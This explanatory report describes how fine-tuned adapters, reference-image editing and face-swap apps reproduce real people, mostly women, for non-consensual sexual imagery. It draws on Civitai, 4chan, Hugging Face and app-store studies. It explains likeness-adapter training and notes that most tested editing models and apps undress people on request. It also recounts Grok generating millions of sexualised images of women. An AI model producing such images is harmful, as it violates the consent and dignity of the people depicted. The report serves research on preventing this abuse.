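# Controls on fine-tuning open image models to reproduce real people

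## How does a small add-on file make an image model reproduce one person?

Text-to-image models turn a written description into a picture. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and give customers access through a website, while others publish the model itself, so that anyone can download it, run it on a home computer and alter it. Stable Diffusion, the first large open text-to-image model, came out in 2022. Hobbyists have altered it and its successors ever since, mostly with adapters, which are small files of extra parameters that change what the model draws. An adapter can add a painting style, a cartoon character or a kind of clothing. A likeness adapter reproduces the face and body of one identifiable real person. People publish likeness adapters on hosting platforms such as Civitai and Hugging Face, where others download them, often to make sexual pictures of someone who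 never agreed to it.

To control this, platforms ban files, legislatures ban images or the tools for making them, and researchers try to build models that resist training on a face or to alter photographs so that they spoil the training. How well any of these measures can work depends a good deal on what is inside the file, which takes a little mathematics to explain.

### Guessing the noise

Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer family of open models from the company Black Forest Labs, both grew out of work on diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the commonest way to train one. Take a photograph and mix random static into it. The amount of static depends on a step number $t$, which runs from 1 (a faint speckle) to 1,000 (almost nothing but static). Give the network the spoiled picture and the step number, and have it guess which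 static went in. Written out, the spoiled picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the static, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Training then makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

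Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the static, $\theta$ is the set of all the network's parameters (also called weights), $c$ is the caption in numerical form, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures, step numbers and draws of static. The loss is the average squared distance between the true static and the estimate.

The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that guessing the noise in a picture is equivalent to guessing the clean picture, since anyone who has the noisy picture and one of the two can work out the other. When the noise is heavy, the pixels reveal little, and a good guess has to rely on what pictures with that caption generally look like. The network's weights therefore end up holding a great deal of knowledge about what things look like. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that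 the network predicts, and repeats.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. The system works on a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computation. It feeds in the caption through "cross-attention" layers, where grids of learned numbers (matrices) relate each region of the picture to each word. Adapters alter matrices of this kind.

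Flux's network predicts a velocity, the straight-line direction from static to picture, whereas older models predict the static itself. Black Forest Labs published no full technical account of Flux, so *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs the design from the source code. Adding a face works in much the same way as in older models, because training still adjusts a set of weights to reduce a squared error.

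### What the download changes

A company that hosts an image model can reject a customer's request, check the picture before returning it, or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, has no such chance to intervene. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of how people share models of real individuals, points out that users run and modify open models on local devices, where the developer can't see what they do. It adds that filters often fail there because a person who runs the whole program decides which parts of it to run.

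The weights also make it possible to fine-tune the model, that is, to train the finished model further on a small set of new examples. This matters more than the missing filter. A base model (the general model, before anyone adds to it) can draw a convincing woman of a certain age with a certain haircut, but not a particular private individual who was absent from its training pictures. No wording will fix that, since even a very detailed description fits many faces. Fine-tuning can fix it, but requires access to the weights. A hosted service may also offer fine-tuning, but the company sets the terms and monitors the use.

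### From one invented word to a retrained model

In August 2022, two research groups published methods for teaching an image model to reproduce a particular subject from three to five photographs. Their examples include clocks, teapots and dogs.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, left the model entirely alone. A text-to-image system first converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding vector. Their method, textual inversion, invents a new word, written $S_*$, and searches for the vector $v_*$ that makes the frozen model best at removing noise from the sample photographs under captions like "A photo of $S_*$":

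$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(v))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Training uses the same loss as before but adjusts only a single vector and keeps every weight fixed. The invented word then works like any other word in a prompt. A user can ask for its subject on a beach or in an oil painting, and Gal and colleagues also combined two invented words in one prompt to show an object in the style of something else. The frozen model can still draw only what it could already draw, and the vector specifies very precisely which of those things to draw.

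Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) made the opposite choice in *DreamBooth* and retrained every layer. They captioned each sample photograph with a rare word followed by an ordinary noun for the class, as in "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for the rare word. The word has to be rare because training would first have to undo the meaning of a common one. The ordinary noun ties the new subject to what the model has already learned about dogs. On a score of visual resemblance to the subject, training with the correct noun reached 0.744, compared with 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with none. General knowledge of the class also let the retrained model draw a particular cat from behind after training on four photographs of its front.

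Retraining everything on a few pictures has a cost, which Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. The model starts to forget other dogs, and "a dog" comes out looking like this dog. It may also get stuck on the poses in the photographs. Their remedy was to have the untouched model generate a batch of ordinary dogs first, and to train on both sets together:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_{t'}, t', c')\rVert^2\,\right]$$

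(The paper's formula is in terms of the clean picture and has an extra weighting, but the idea is the same.) The first term covers the subject's photographs $x$ with the caption $c$, "a [V] dog". The second, the prior-preservation term, covers the generated pictures $x'$ with the caption $c'$, "a dog", each with its own static and step number. $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Adding this term made random dogs resemble the subject less, as intended (0.493, down from 0.664), but likeness to the subject itself also fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.684.

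Ruiz and colleagues also asked 72 people to compare DreamBooth with textual inversion on Stable Diffusion. The raters judged DreamBooth more faithful to the subject in 68 percent of comparisons and textual inversion in 22 percent. For faithfulness to the prompt, the figures were 81 and 12 percent. The test covered 30 subjects, of which 21 were objects and nine were pets or other live subjects. None were people, so these figures do not measure how well the method copies a human face. But the same procedure can be applied to a person without changes, using "woman" as the class noun instead of "dog".

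The obstacle was file size. Retraining every layer produces a second full copy of the model, many gigabytes large, for each person depicted.

### LoRA and its arithmetic

The remedy for that already existed, in research on language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to adapt very large models to many tasks without storing a full copy for each. They guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is simple, even when the matrix is not, and that a product of two thin matrices could therefore express it. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights frozen and trains only the thin pair:

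$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$W$ is a matrix of the base model, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and it never changes. $W'$ is the matrix the program uses when the adapter is on. The file contains $B$, which has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$, which has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The person training the adapter chooses the rank $r$, a small whole number. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by $r$ keeps that strength roughly steady when $r$ changes. Training starts with $B$ full of zeros, so $W'$ equals $W$ at first.

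In the product $BA$, $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands them back to full width, so the correction can respond to only $r$ features of the input. This limit might be too restrictive for teaching a model a new language, but a model that already draws faces well needs to change very little to reproduce one person's face.

Flux handles each piece of picture or text as a list of 3,072 numbers, according to Greenberg, so a square matrix that maps one such list to another has

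$$3{,}072 \times 3{,}072 = 9{,}437{,}184$$

entries. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 3,072 × 16 numbers for $B$ and 16 × 3,072 for $A$:

$$49{,}152 + 49{,}152 = 98{,}304$$

The two thin matrices together hold 1/96 as many numbers as the matrix they correct, or about 1 percent. They would not hold as many as that matrix until rank 1,536.

Likeness adapters are hard to control mostly because of that ratio. Training takes less memory because the computer keeps its running notes (the "optimizer states") only for the numbers being changed. On the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saved file shrank even more, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, because they used a very low rank and adapted only some of the matrices. An image adapter is small for the same reasons, so it can be attached to a message or uploaded in a minute,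 and anyone with a compatible base model can load it quickly. It doesn't work without one.

DreamBooth sets the captions and loss used in training, and LoRA limits which numbers training can change, so a person can use both at once. *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on sexual deepfakes, calls both standard tools in the communities that make such images. Four in five of the likeness files that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai were labelled LoRA.

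Hawkins and colleagues report that training a likeness model takes about 20 photographs, one consumer graphics card and about 15 minutes. They took these figures from model descriptions, platform guidance and online tutorials, and did not train a model themselves. Tutorial writers have an incentive to make the process sound easy, and some of the most popular files were reportedly trained on around 200 photographs. The figures are therefore useful only as orders of magnitude: tens of photographs or a few hundred, minutes or hours of training, and a computer that an individual can own. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), a study of Civitai, notes that graphical programs let people do this without advanced technical knowledge.

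### Adding adapters together

Because an adapter is something to add to a matrix, a user can add two:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha_1}{r_1}B_1A_1 + \frac{\alpha_2}{r_2}B_2A_2$$

Hu and colleagues pointed out that a program can switch tasks quickly by subtracting one $BA$ and adding another $B'A'$. Adding both at once also works, and image makers do it routinely. The records attached to pictures on Civitai, which Wagner and Cetinic collected, list the base model and adapters used for each picture. A good result isn't guaranteed, because two corrections from separate training runs may change the same matrix in conflicting ways.

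The face and the sexual content in an abusive image can therefore come from different files. One person trains a likeness adapter on ordinary holiday photographs, and another trains a nudity adapter with no real individual in mind. A third person loads both, or loads the likeness adapter into a base model that already produces sexual images. The likeness adapter makes the result an image of a particular woman, but it may contain nothing sexual and have innocent sample pictures on its page. In that case, a rule that only checks the likeness file for sexual content will miss it.

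### One photograph and no training

An image model can now reproduce a person without an adapter. In reference-image editing, the user supplies a photograph and an instruction, and the model produces a new picture of the same person without any training on that person. One such model is FLUX.1 Kontext, which Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) describe in a report from Black Forest Labs. It turns the photograph into a sequence of numerical tokens and appends them to the tokens of the picture it is generating, so the network can use the photograph at every step. It generates a picture in three to five seconds.

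For reference-image editing, the developer trains the model in advance on millions of pairs of related images, teaching it to carry a subject from one picture to another. An adapter requires someone to gather photographs and train on each new face, which produces a file that a platform could find and delete. Reference-image editing produces no such file, because it needs only the general model and a photograph, which may have come straight from a social media profile.

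Neither route clearly gives better quality. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs, reports resemblance scores from before any protection was applied. DreamBooth, which trains on each person, scored 0.455. Six methods that need no such training scored from 0.301 to 0.667, three above DreamBooth and three below.

### Scoring a likeness

Those scores come from face recognition, and most use ArcFace, a method that Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) introduced, or a close relative of it. A network takes a cropped, aligned face and returns 512 numbers, called a face embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow in 512-dimensional space. Training moves arrows for the same person closer together and arrows for different people further apart, with an extra margin of angle to make the separation stricter. In one of their tests, the network correctly classified 99.53 percent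 of photograph pairs as showing the same person or different people.

To score a generated picture, researchers compute its embedding $g$ and that of a real photograph, $p$, and take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{g \cdot p}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles, which the network treats as different faces. Studies of protective techniques often report success as a fall in this score, so its weaknesses matter when interpreting their results.

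*AnyPhoto* (2026), which presents a system for generating several people in one picture, notes that a method can get a top face-similarity score by pasting in the supplied face unchanged, even when the prompt calls for a different pose or expression. The paper's main score therefore compares the output with a separate target picture of the same person. Face-similarity scores are also less reliable for drawings and other heavily stylised pictures, a limitation that *When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026) acknowledges in its own results.

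Average scores are a bigger problem, because they hide how often a method produces a good likeness. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), a benchmark, therefore reports the average alongside a match rate, which is the share of outputs whose score passes a chosen threshold. Suppose one method always scores 0.5, and another scores 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Both average 0.5, but the second is far more dangerous, because somebody who wants a fake picture of a classmate can generate fifty and keep the best. For the same reason, a protection that halves the average may leave plenty of usable pictures. Whatever the threshold, the match rate also doesn't measure whether the classmate's friends would recognise her, especially if her name is in the caption.

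### Consent, and why a label does not help

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or intimate images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The term is older than generative AI and also covers leaked private photographs, but here it mostly refers to images that a model produced. The images don't have to show full nudity. Qiwei and colleagues cite pictures in which someone used AI to remove a woman's hijab.

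Qiwei and colleagues distinguish two harms from deepfakes. Viewers may believe something false, and the person pictured loses control over how others see her body, whether or not anyone is fooled. The word "deepfake" emphasizes the first harm. A faked video of a politician can cause both, but non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) causes the second alone. The best evidence is that prominent forums for these images already label them as fake, and people still trade them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reached the same view in a 2024 case, where it rejected labelling because "the harms stem from the sharing and viewing of these images".

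Sometimes a known fake surely does less damage than a believed one. For example, an employer who knows a picture is synthetic has less reason to act on it. That reduces the harm, but the person shown still has not consented.

Much of the technical work on deepfakes goes into telling real pictures from synthetic ones. Qiwei and colleagues examined 39 highly cited papers on such defences. Thirty-four never mentioned non-consensual intimate imagery, five mentioned it in passing, and none designed anything for it. Even a perfect detector would label a consensual AI nude and an abusive one as synthetic, without distinguishing between them. Qiwei and colleagues propose judging a defence by whether it stops someone from reproducing a specific person's likeness, or at least makes that harder.

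## Who makes and shares these files, and whom do they depict?

Until Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, people could easily search the site for a model of a named person. Each file had a public page with tags, sample pictures and a download count. Three research teams copied those records before the ban. Their data all end in December 2024 or January 2025, so their figures don't cover what is online now.

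Making and sharing a likeness adapter can involve several parties. The trainer collects photographs of someone and runs the training. The uploader publishes the file and is often also the trainer, though the site's records can't confirm this. The requester offers a reward for a file or picture of a particular person. The downloader uses the finished file to make images, often on a home computer. The host stores the files, runs the search and sets the rules on what people may post and earn. The person in the photographs usually has no say in any of this and may never learn that the file exists.

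### Two counts that nearly agree

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's API to list every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, 80 percent of them labelled as LoRAs, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. The earliest dates from November 2022, the month the site opened. Monthly uploads jumped in August 2024, when the base model Flux came out. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the new model drew people in, though they did not test other explanations. In December 2024, uploaders added almost 2,400 models.

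Each file was downloaded about 433 times on average. That number is hard to interpret because someone who downloads a file may never open it or may make ten thousand pictures with it.

The same team also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name, dropped the rarely used ones, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict real people. Nearly all of these were on Civitai, where they made up 11 percent of the Stable Diffusion files and 35 percent of the Flux files. Hugging Face had fewer than 200 such models.

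The share among Flux files was also rising. Of the Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, 44.3 percent depicted real people. However, the team had left out Civitai files with fewer than 250 downloads, so the figure covers only files that became popular within weeks. If likeness adapters collect downloads faster than other adapters, such as those for watercolour styles, they made up a smaller share of all Flux LoRAs uploaded that month.

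Wagner and Cetinic started from Civitai's whole catalogue, which held 231,252 models on 19 January 2025, including 221,304 adapters. A "person of interest" field in Civitai's records marks models of real people, and 33,804 adapters (15.27 percent) had this field.

The two totals differ by only 635, but they measure slightly different things. Uploaders choose the "Celebrity" tag, partly to help others find the file, while the "person of interest" flag is part of the platform's system for handling real people. A file of a little-known streamer might have only the flag because its uploader didn't think of her as a celebrity, and a file that mixes several famous faces might have only the tag. The tag count also includes complete models, which Wagner and Cetinic excluded. Neither team checked its list against the other's, so the overlap may be smaller than the totals suggest, and both counts would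 miss a file with neither mark. Still, two different ways of marking files gave nearly the same total, which is a good reason to trust the order of magnitude.

### Busy uploaders and small tips

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 files uploaded by 2,804 accounts, an average of 12 each. One account had posted 975 files, nearly 3 percent of the total. About half of the accounts, 1,397, had posted only one file each, and together they supplied 4 percent of the total. The other accounts averaged about 23 files each.

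Hawkins and colleagues conclude that banning the most active accounts could slow the supply. That seems right for the number of files, although they don't report enough of the distribution to show how many accounts a site would have to close. It is less clear that bans would remove the most harmful files. An uploader with hundreds of models is probably working through lists of actresses, while somebody who wants to humiliate a former partner needs only one file and would appear in these data, if at all, among the 1,397.

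Money does little to explain why people uploaded so many files. Civitai sells a virtual currency called Buzz at 1,000 to the dollar, and users can tip uploaders with it. All the "Celebrity" models together had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth about $1,500, or four cents per file.

Status may have mattered more than money. Wagner and Cetinic describe a public leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and votes that decided which models the site featured in its own online image generator. They argue that such rewards favour whatever gets the most attention. This is a plausible reading of the design, but no one in these studies interviewed uploaders, and some may have just enjoyed making the models or traded them for other files. The site's records also omit any money uploaders earned elsewhere.

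### Mostly women, and not only stars

Hawkins and colleagues labelled roughly 2,080 files by hand and found that 96 percent depicted women, based on the name in each file's title. Downloads on Civitai were even more skewed, with more than 1.45 million for files of women and about 24,000 for files of men. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man, and two mixed groups.

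The imbalance goes beyond models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic found that, across all of Civitai, 21 percent of models tagged "woman" were also tagged "sexy", compared with about 1 percent of adapters tagged "man".

Most of the top 100 files depicted famous people. Forty-six depicted people in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. But demand clearly extended beyond a few dozen film stars, since the top 100 received only about 1.43 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total. The other 34,339 files averaged about 390 downloads each, though some surely had hardly any and others thousands.

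Files tagged "Celebrity" can depict people who are not widely known. Hawkins and colleagues found 1,165 files tagged for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for Twitch and 287 for TikTok. One person whose file had both the Instagram and "Celebrity" tags had fewer than 10,000 followers. Hawkins and colleagues give this case only as an example and did not count others like it, so the share of barely public people is unknown.

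Wagner and Cetinic tried to identify everyone depicted. Software extracted a name from each file name, and three language models predicted the person's full name, country, gender and professions. The researchers kept an entry only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. After they merged files of the same person, 8,243 individuals remained. Acting was the most common profession for both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and the Japanese group included an unusual number of voice actors.

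The method behind that list could only identify victims with a public record. A language model cannot recognise a nurse or a student from her name, and its instructions were to answer "unknown" when in doubt. The list would therefore omit private individuals, however many there were.

Tags give only a rough idea of how uploaders expected others to use the files. Nearly 5,000 of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5 percent, had the tag "sexy", and 2,975 had a tag for pornographic performers. Only 77 had the tag "nude". Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people at the time, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many did, citing page descriptions that hint at sexual use without showing any. But "sexy" might also describe something as mild as a person in an evening dress.

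### Paying for a face

404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* (November 2023) describes a new Civitai system that let users offer to pay for a model of a particular person if they couldn't find one. The requester wrote a description, added sample pictures and set a reward in Buzz, which went to the best entry. Many early requests were for celebrities and influencers, nearly all women, and at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online. An influencer who found a bounty on her own likeness told 404 Media, "I don't know what measures I could take".

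Unlike a tip, a bounty begins with a request. Someone names a person, and an uploader can earn a reward for making a file that reproduces her likeness.

For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected all the public requests they could find from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025, a total of 4,847. About three in five asked for a LoRA, and most of the rest asked for finished images. Requesters had chosen a winner for 84 percent of requests. The average reward was $5.30 for a non-explicit request and $6.00 for an explicit one. These are minimum figures, because comments under the requests suggest that some people also paid unofficially.

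Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to find requests for real people, then checked its hits by hand. They confirmed 323, or about 7 percent of all the requests. Of these, 289 were for women, 31 were for men and one was for a non-binary person. The other two named several people or nobody in particular. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models.

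Only 24 of the 323 requests were explicit, meaning that Civitai had rated at least one sample picture as adult. This count may be too low, because a request with tame pictures counted as non-explicit even if its text asked for adult material. The language model also refused to process explicit pictures, so it saw only the title and description of explicit requests and would have missed any that identified their subject only through a photograph. More importantly, users can combine adapters, so a LoRA requested to show an actress in ordinary clothes works just as well for abuse.

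The busiest fifth of requesters posted about 56 percent of requests for real people, compared with 53 percent of non-explicit requests and 49 percent of explicit ones. Ghosh and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone posts equally often and approaches 1 when one person posts everything. It was 0.45 for real people, 0.41 for non-explicit requests and 0.37 for explicit ones. These differences are modest. Uploads were more concentrated than any of these types of request, since figures from Hawkins and colleagues imply a coefficient of at least 0.46. That minimum assumes that every account with more than one file posted the same number, but one of them had posted 975.

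Civitai placed a notice on many requests for real people. It said that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were allowed, and it gave the person depicted, or a legal representative, a way to ask for removal. The notice appeared on only 58.3 percent of the explicit requests for real people, where it mattered most, compared with 85.6 percent of the non-explicit ones.

Civitai's notice was missing from 43 of 299 non-explicit requests and 10 of 24 explicit ones. Ten cases are not many, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance alone. The cause is unclear because Civitai doesn't document how it assigns the notice. If it relied on requesters to admit that their subject was real, those with something to hide would have been the least likely to do so. If it used an automatic detector, the detector might have missed the same requests for some other reason. Civitai banned requests for real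 people in August 2024, but some kept appearing.

Civitai, which hosted the market, had its own interest in keeping it busy. By November 2024 the site had about three million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, and investors had put more than $5 million into the company. Requests for real people were a small part of the site's activity, and payments for all 4,847 requests came to only about $27,000. The requests were probably valuable to the site because they brought people back.

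### Files made with consent

Some likeness adapters do no harm to the person they depict. Someone can train one on their own face to try out haircuts or appear in a fantasy painting. An actor can license one to a studio for costume tests, and an adult performer can use one to sell pictures of scenes that never took place. These files are technically the same as abusive ones. The difference is that the person depicted agreed to their use, which the files don't record.

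Few of the public files seem to have been made with the subject's consent. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the model pages they examined. An uploader might have had permission and not mentioned it, but that is unlikely to be true of thousands of files depicting well-known actresses. Pornographic performers who agreed to make certain films did not thereby agree to let strangers generate others.

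People with honest purposes also have less reason to publish these files. Someone who wants self-portraits can train a file and keep it private, so Civitai's records probably understate legitimate use. A performer who publishes a file of herself takes a risk, because she may have agreed only to fashion pictures and cannot stop downloaders from making other kinds.

Claims of consent are hard to check. Ghosh and colleagues found four requests in which the requester claimed that the subject was themselves or their spouse. Three said they wanted pictures of themselves, and one of those seemed open to explicit results. The fourth said that the sample pictures showed his wife, after other users had questioned the ethics of his request. That may have been true, but the site gave her no way to confirm it or object, and left the people competing for the reward to decide whether to believe him.

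### What the site's records leave out

A host can record that somebody downloaded a file but not what that person then made with it at home, and none of the three studies could record this either. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, to avoid adding to the harm. The training captions stored inside some files are weak evidence of what people make. Among the popular adapters of real people that Wagner and Cetinic examined, 42.6 percent had captions with words from an anime picture site's tag list, which contains many sexual terms. But automatic captioning software produced those words, and many of its tags are innocent, such as "red dress".

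The records also leave out files that never reached a public host. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes some of these files, using 282,154 comments from threads on the anonymous message board 4chan where people make and trade sexual images of real people. The comments date from June to November 2025, after the bans, so the numbers can't simply be added to the earlier ones. Guides that circulated in the threads linked to 156 adapters of 141 famous women, and to none of men. People shared these files directly between their computers, without any model-hosting site.

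Some forum users also taught others, a role that is easy to miss in a host's records. Medeiros and colleagues classed only 1.3 percent of the comments as offering instruction or resources. But of the 71 named users who started posting generated images during the study after first taking part in other ways, 40 had earlier exchanged comments with a teacher. The researchers see this as a sign that teaching leads onlookers to make images. That may well be true, but they don't report how many of the users who never made anything had also talked to teachers, and more than 95 percent of the comments were anonymous, so the people who wrote them couldn't be followed over time.

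Asking for free pictures rarely worked. Of 17,702 comments that asked for an image, only 62 got one in reply, according to the team's automatic labels. Those labels miss some cases, but the success rate was still far lower than on Civitai, where 84 percent of all paid requests ended in a reward. People who get no answer may give up, pay for a commercial service or learn to make the images themselves.

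Private individuals appear more clearly in the threads than in any of the Civitai data. Medeiros and colleagues' keyword search flagged 1,259 comments as targeting private people, less than half a percent of the total. In one thread, a user asked how to make sexual images of people they knew. A second user told them to follow the usual guide with different photographs and claimed to have trained a LoRA of every girl they knew.

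That claim is impossible to verify. Half a percent is a small share, but the files most likely to depict private people are also the hardest for researchers to count. Strangers have little interest in a file of someone's classmate, and posting it creates evidence against the person who made it. Some long-standing members wrote that they kept their more extreme material for encrypted group chats, and one gave United States law as the reason.

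## How much of the abuse still depends on a file trained for one person?

Making a sexual image of a classmate no longer requires an adapter trained on that person's likeness. Reference-image editing needs only one photograph, so there may be no adapter for a hosting platform to find and delete.

Qiwei and colleagues distinguish two ways of misusing a likeness. In one, a model retains a person's likeness and generates new pictures of them. In the other, someone alters an existing picture, for example by removing the person's clothes or putting their face on a pornographic image. Likeness adapters are used for the first. Editing tools began with the second, but newer ones can also put the person into a new scene.

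No one seems to have counted abusive images by how they were made, so there is no direct figure for how much of the abuse still needs an adapter. Researchers have instead tested what editing tools will produce and, in a few cases, recorded what people request.

### Free demos on Hugging Face

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms, published the most detailed of these studies in July 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined Hugging Face's "Spaces", free demos that let a visitor use a model through a web page without installing it. Hugging Face supplies the computers that run them.

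On 25 June 2026 the team collected the most-liked demos for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent checked the finished picture for sexual content, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. There were nearly 500 demos, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Wood Hassan published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so about 15 had any filter. Reading the code would miss safeguards outside it, such as those inside the model itself.

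Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore also tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing demos. They gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a person and asked in plain words for an undressed version. Seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. The test covered only nine models and one picture, but it showed that popular open models will undress someone when simply asked.

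To find out what people wanted, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing demos and logged what visitors submitted for a week. The demos generated no images and showed every visitor an error message. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A second AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

Seventy-three percent of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83 percent (roughly 650 requests, or three in five of the total) were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph. Ninety-five percent of the people targeted this way were women. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7 percent, targeted a minor. The non-sexual requests were for ordinary edits, such as changing a background or repairing an old photograph.

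The 73 percent figure comes from a few unfiltered demos on one site, and the percentage would probably be much lower for image editing as a whole. Someone with an innocent photograph to edit can use Gemini or ChatGPT, while someone those services have refused has a reason to look for an open demo. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the figure a lower bound because nothing about their demos advertised sexual content, which is doubtful given who is likely to seek out an open demo. Visitors who got an error may also have reworded their request and tried again. The team deliberately logged no accounts or addresses, so the 1,081 requests could have come from far fewer people.

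The most important number for controls on adapters is the share of requests that involved recognisable people, which was only 3.6 percent, or about 39 requests. This probably undercounts public figures, because an AI model that knows a film star's face may not know a minor streamer's. Some visitors may also have uploaded AI-generated pictures of people who don't exist, which would inflate the count of other real people, and Bouchaud and Semenzin couldn't tell how many did. But even if half of the other requests involved invented people or no person at all, recognisable people would make up only about 7 percent of the remaining requests.

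Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent. Hassan's letter cites press reports that the company acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards, and that it considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a demo can produce nonconsensual intimate images. The nonprofit ran it on Hugging Face and found demos that could. Testing each demo is much less work than scanning every image, so the prototype offers a way around the difficulty, though it doesn't refute the company's claim.

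Removing a demo leaves the underlying model available for download. Bouchaud and Semenzin also found models on Hugging Face designed specifically to undress people in photographs. These models work on anyone's picture. A platform that searches only for likeness adapters would miss them, because they aren't trained to reproduce a particular person.

### Face-swap apps

Phone apps let people who have never heard of Hugging Face do something similar. Swapping a face used to require gathering pictures, preparing them and training a model. Many current apps need only two photographs, one of the face and one of the body. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested whether such apps would accept a photograph of a nude body.

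The researchers searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. Many didn't let the user supply both pictures, and others crashed or had disappeared, which left 155 to test. They tried four pairs of AI-generated images on each app, covering a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin. They paid for access when an app required it.

| Result of the four swaps | Apple | Google | Total |
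|---|---|---|---|
| App completed all four | 68 | 41 | 109 |
| App completed some | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| App refused all four | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

Eighty percent of the Apple apps completed every swap, compared with 59 percent of the Google ones. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that store policy may explain the difference. Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple has no specific rule of this kind. If so, Google's rule helps somewhat, but most of the Google apps still completed every swap. In eight of the 16 apps that completed only some swaps, the filter failed only on people with dark skin.

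None of the 155 apps mentioned nudity in its store description, so a reviewer who only reads the listings would miss all of them. Popular apps were no more likely to refuse than obscure ones. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the underlying models were not designed to prevent this use, and that the developers, Apple and Google were not taking the necessary precautions.

About half of the unsafe apps charged for face swapping, at an average price of $5.47. The average reward for an explicit request on Civitai had been $6.00, so a paid app that works on anybody costs about as much as one commissioned file or picture.

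Daffalla and colleagues measured only what the apps allow. They recorded whether the face ended up on the body, but not how convincing it looked, and they had no data on how often customers make nude images. An app with 100 million installs may have very few users who would ever try to make one.

### What happened when Grok's owner changed the rules

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did leave a record of its use because it posted its pictures from a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs with requests that Grok undress the person or put her in a bikini, and they didn't have to get around a safeguard to do so. Requests soared after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December.

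In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

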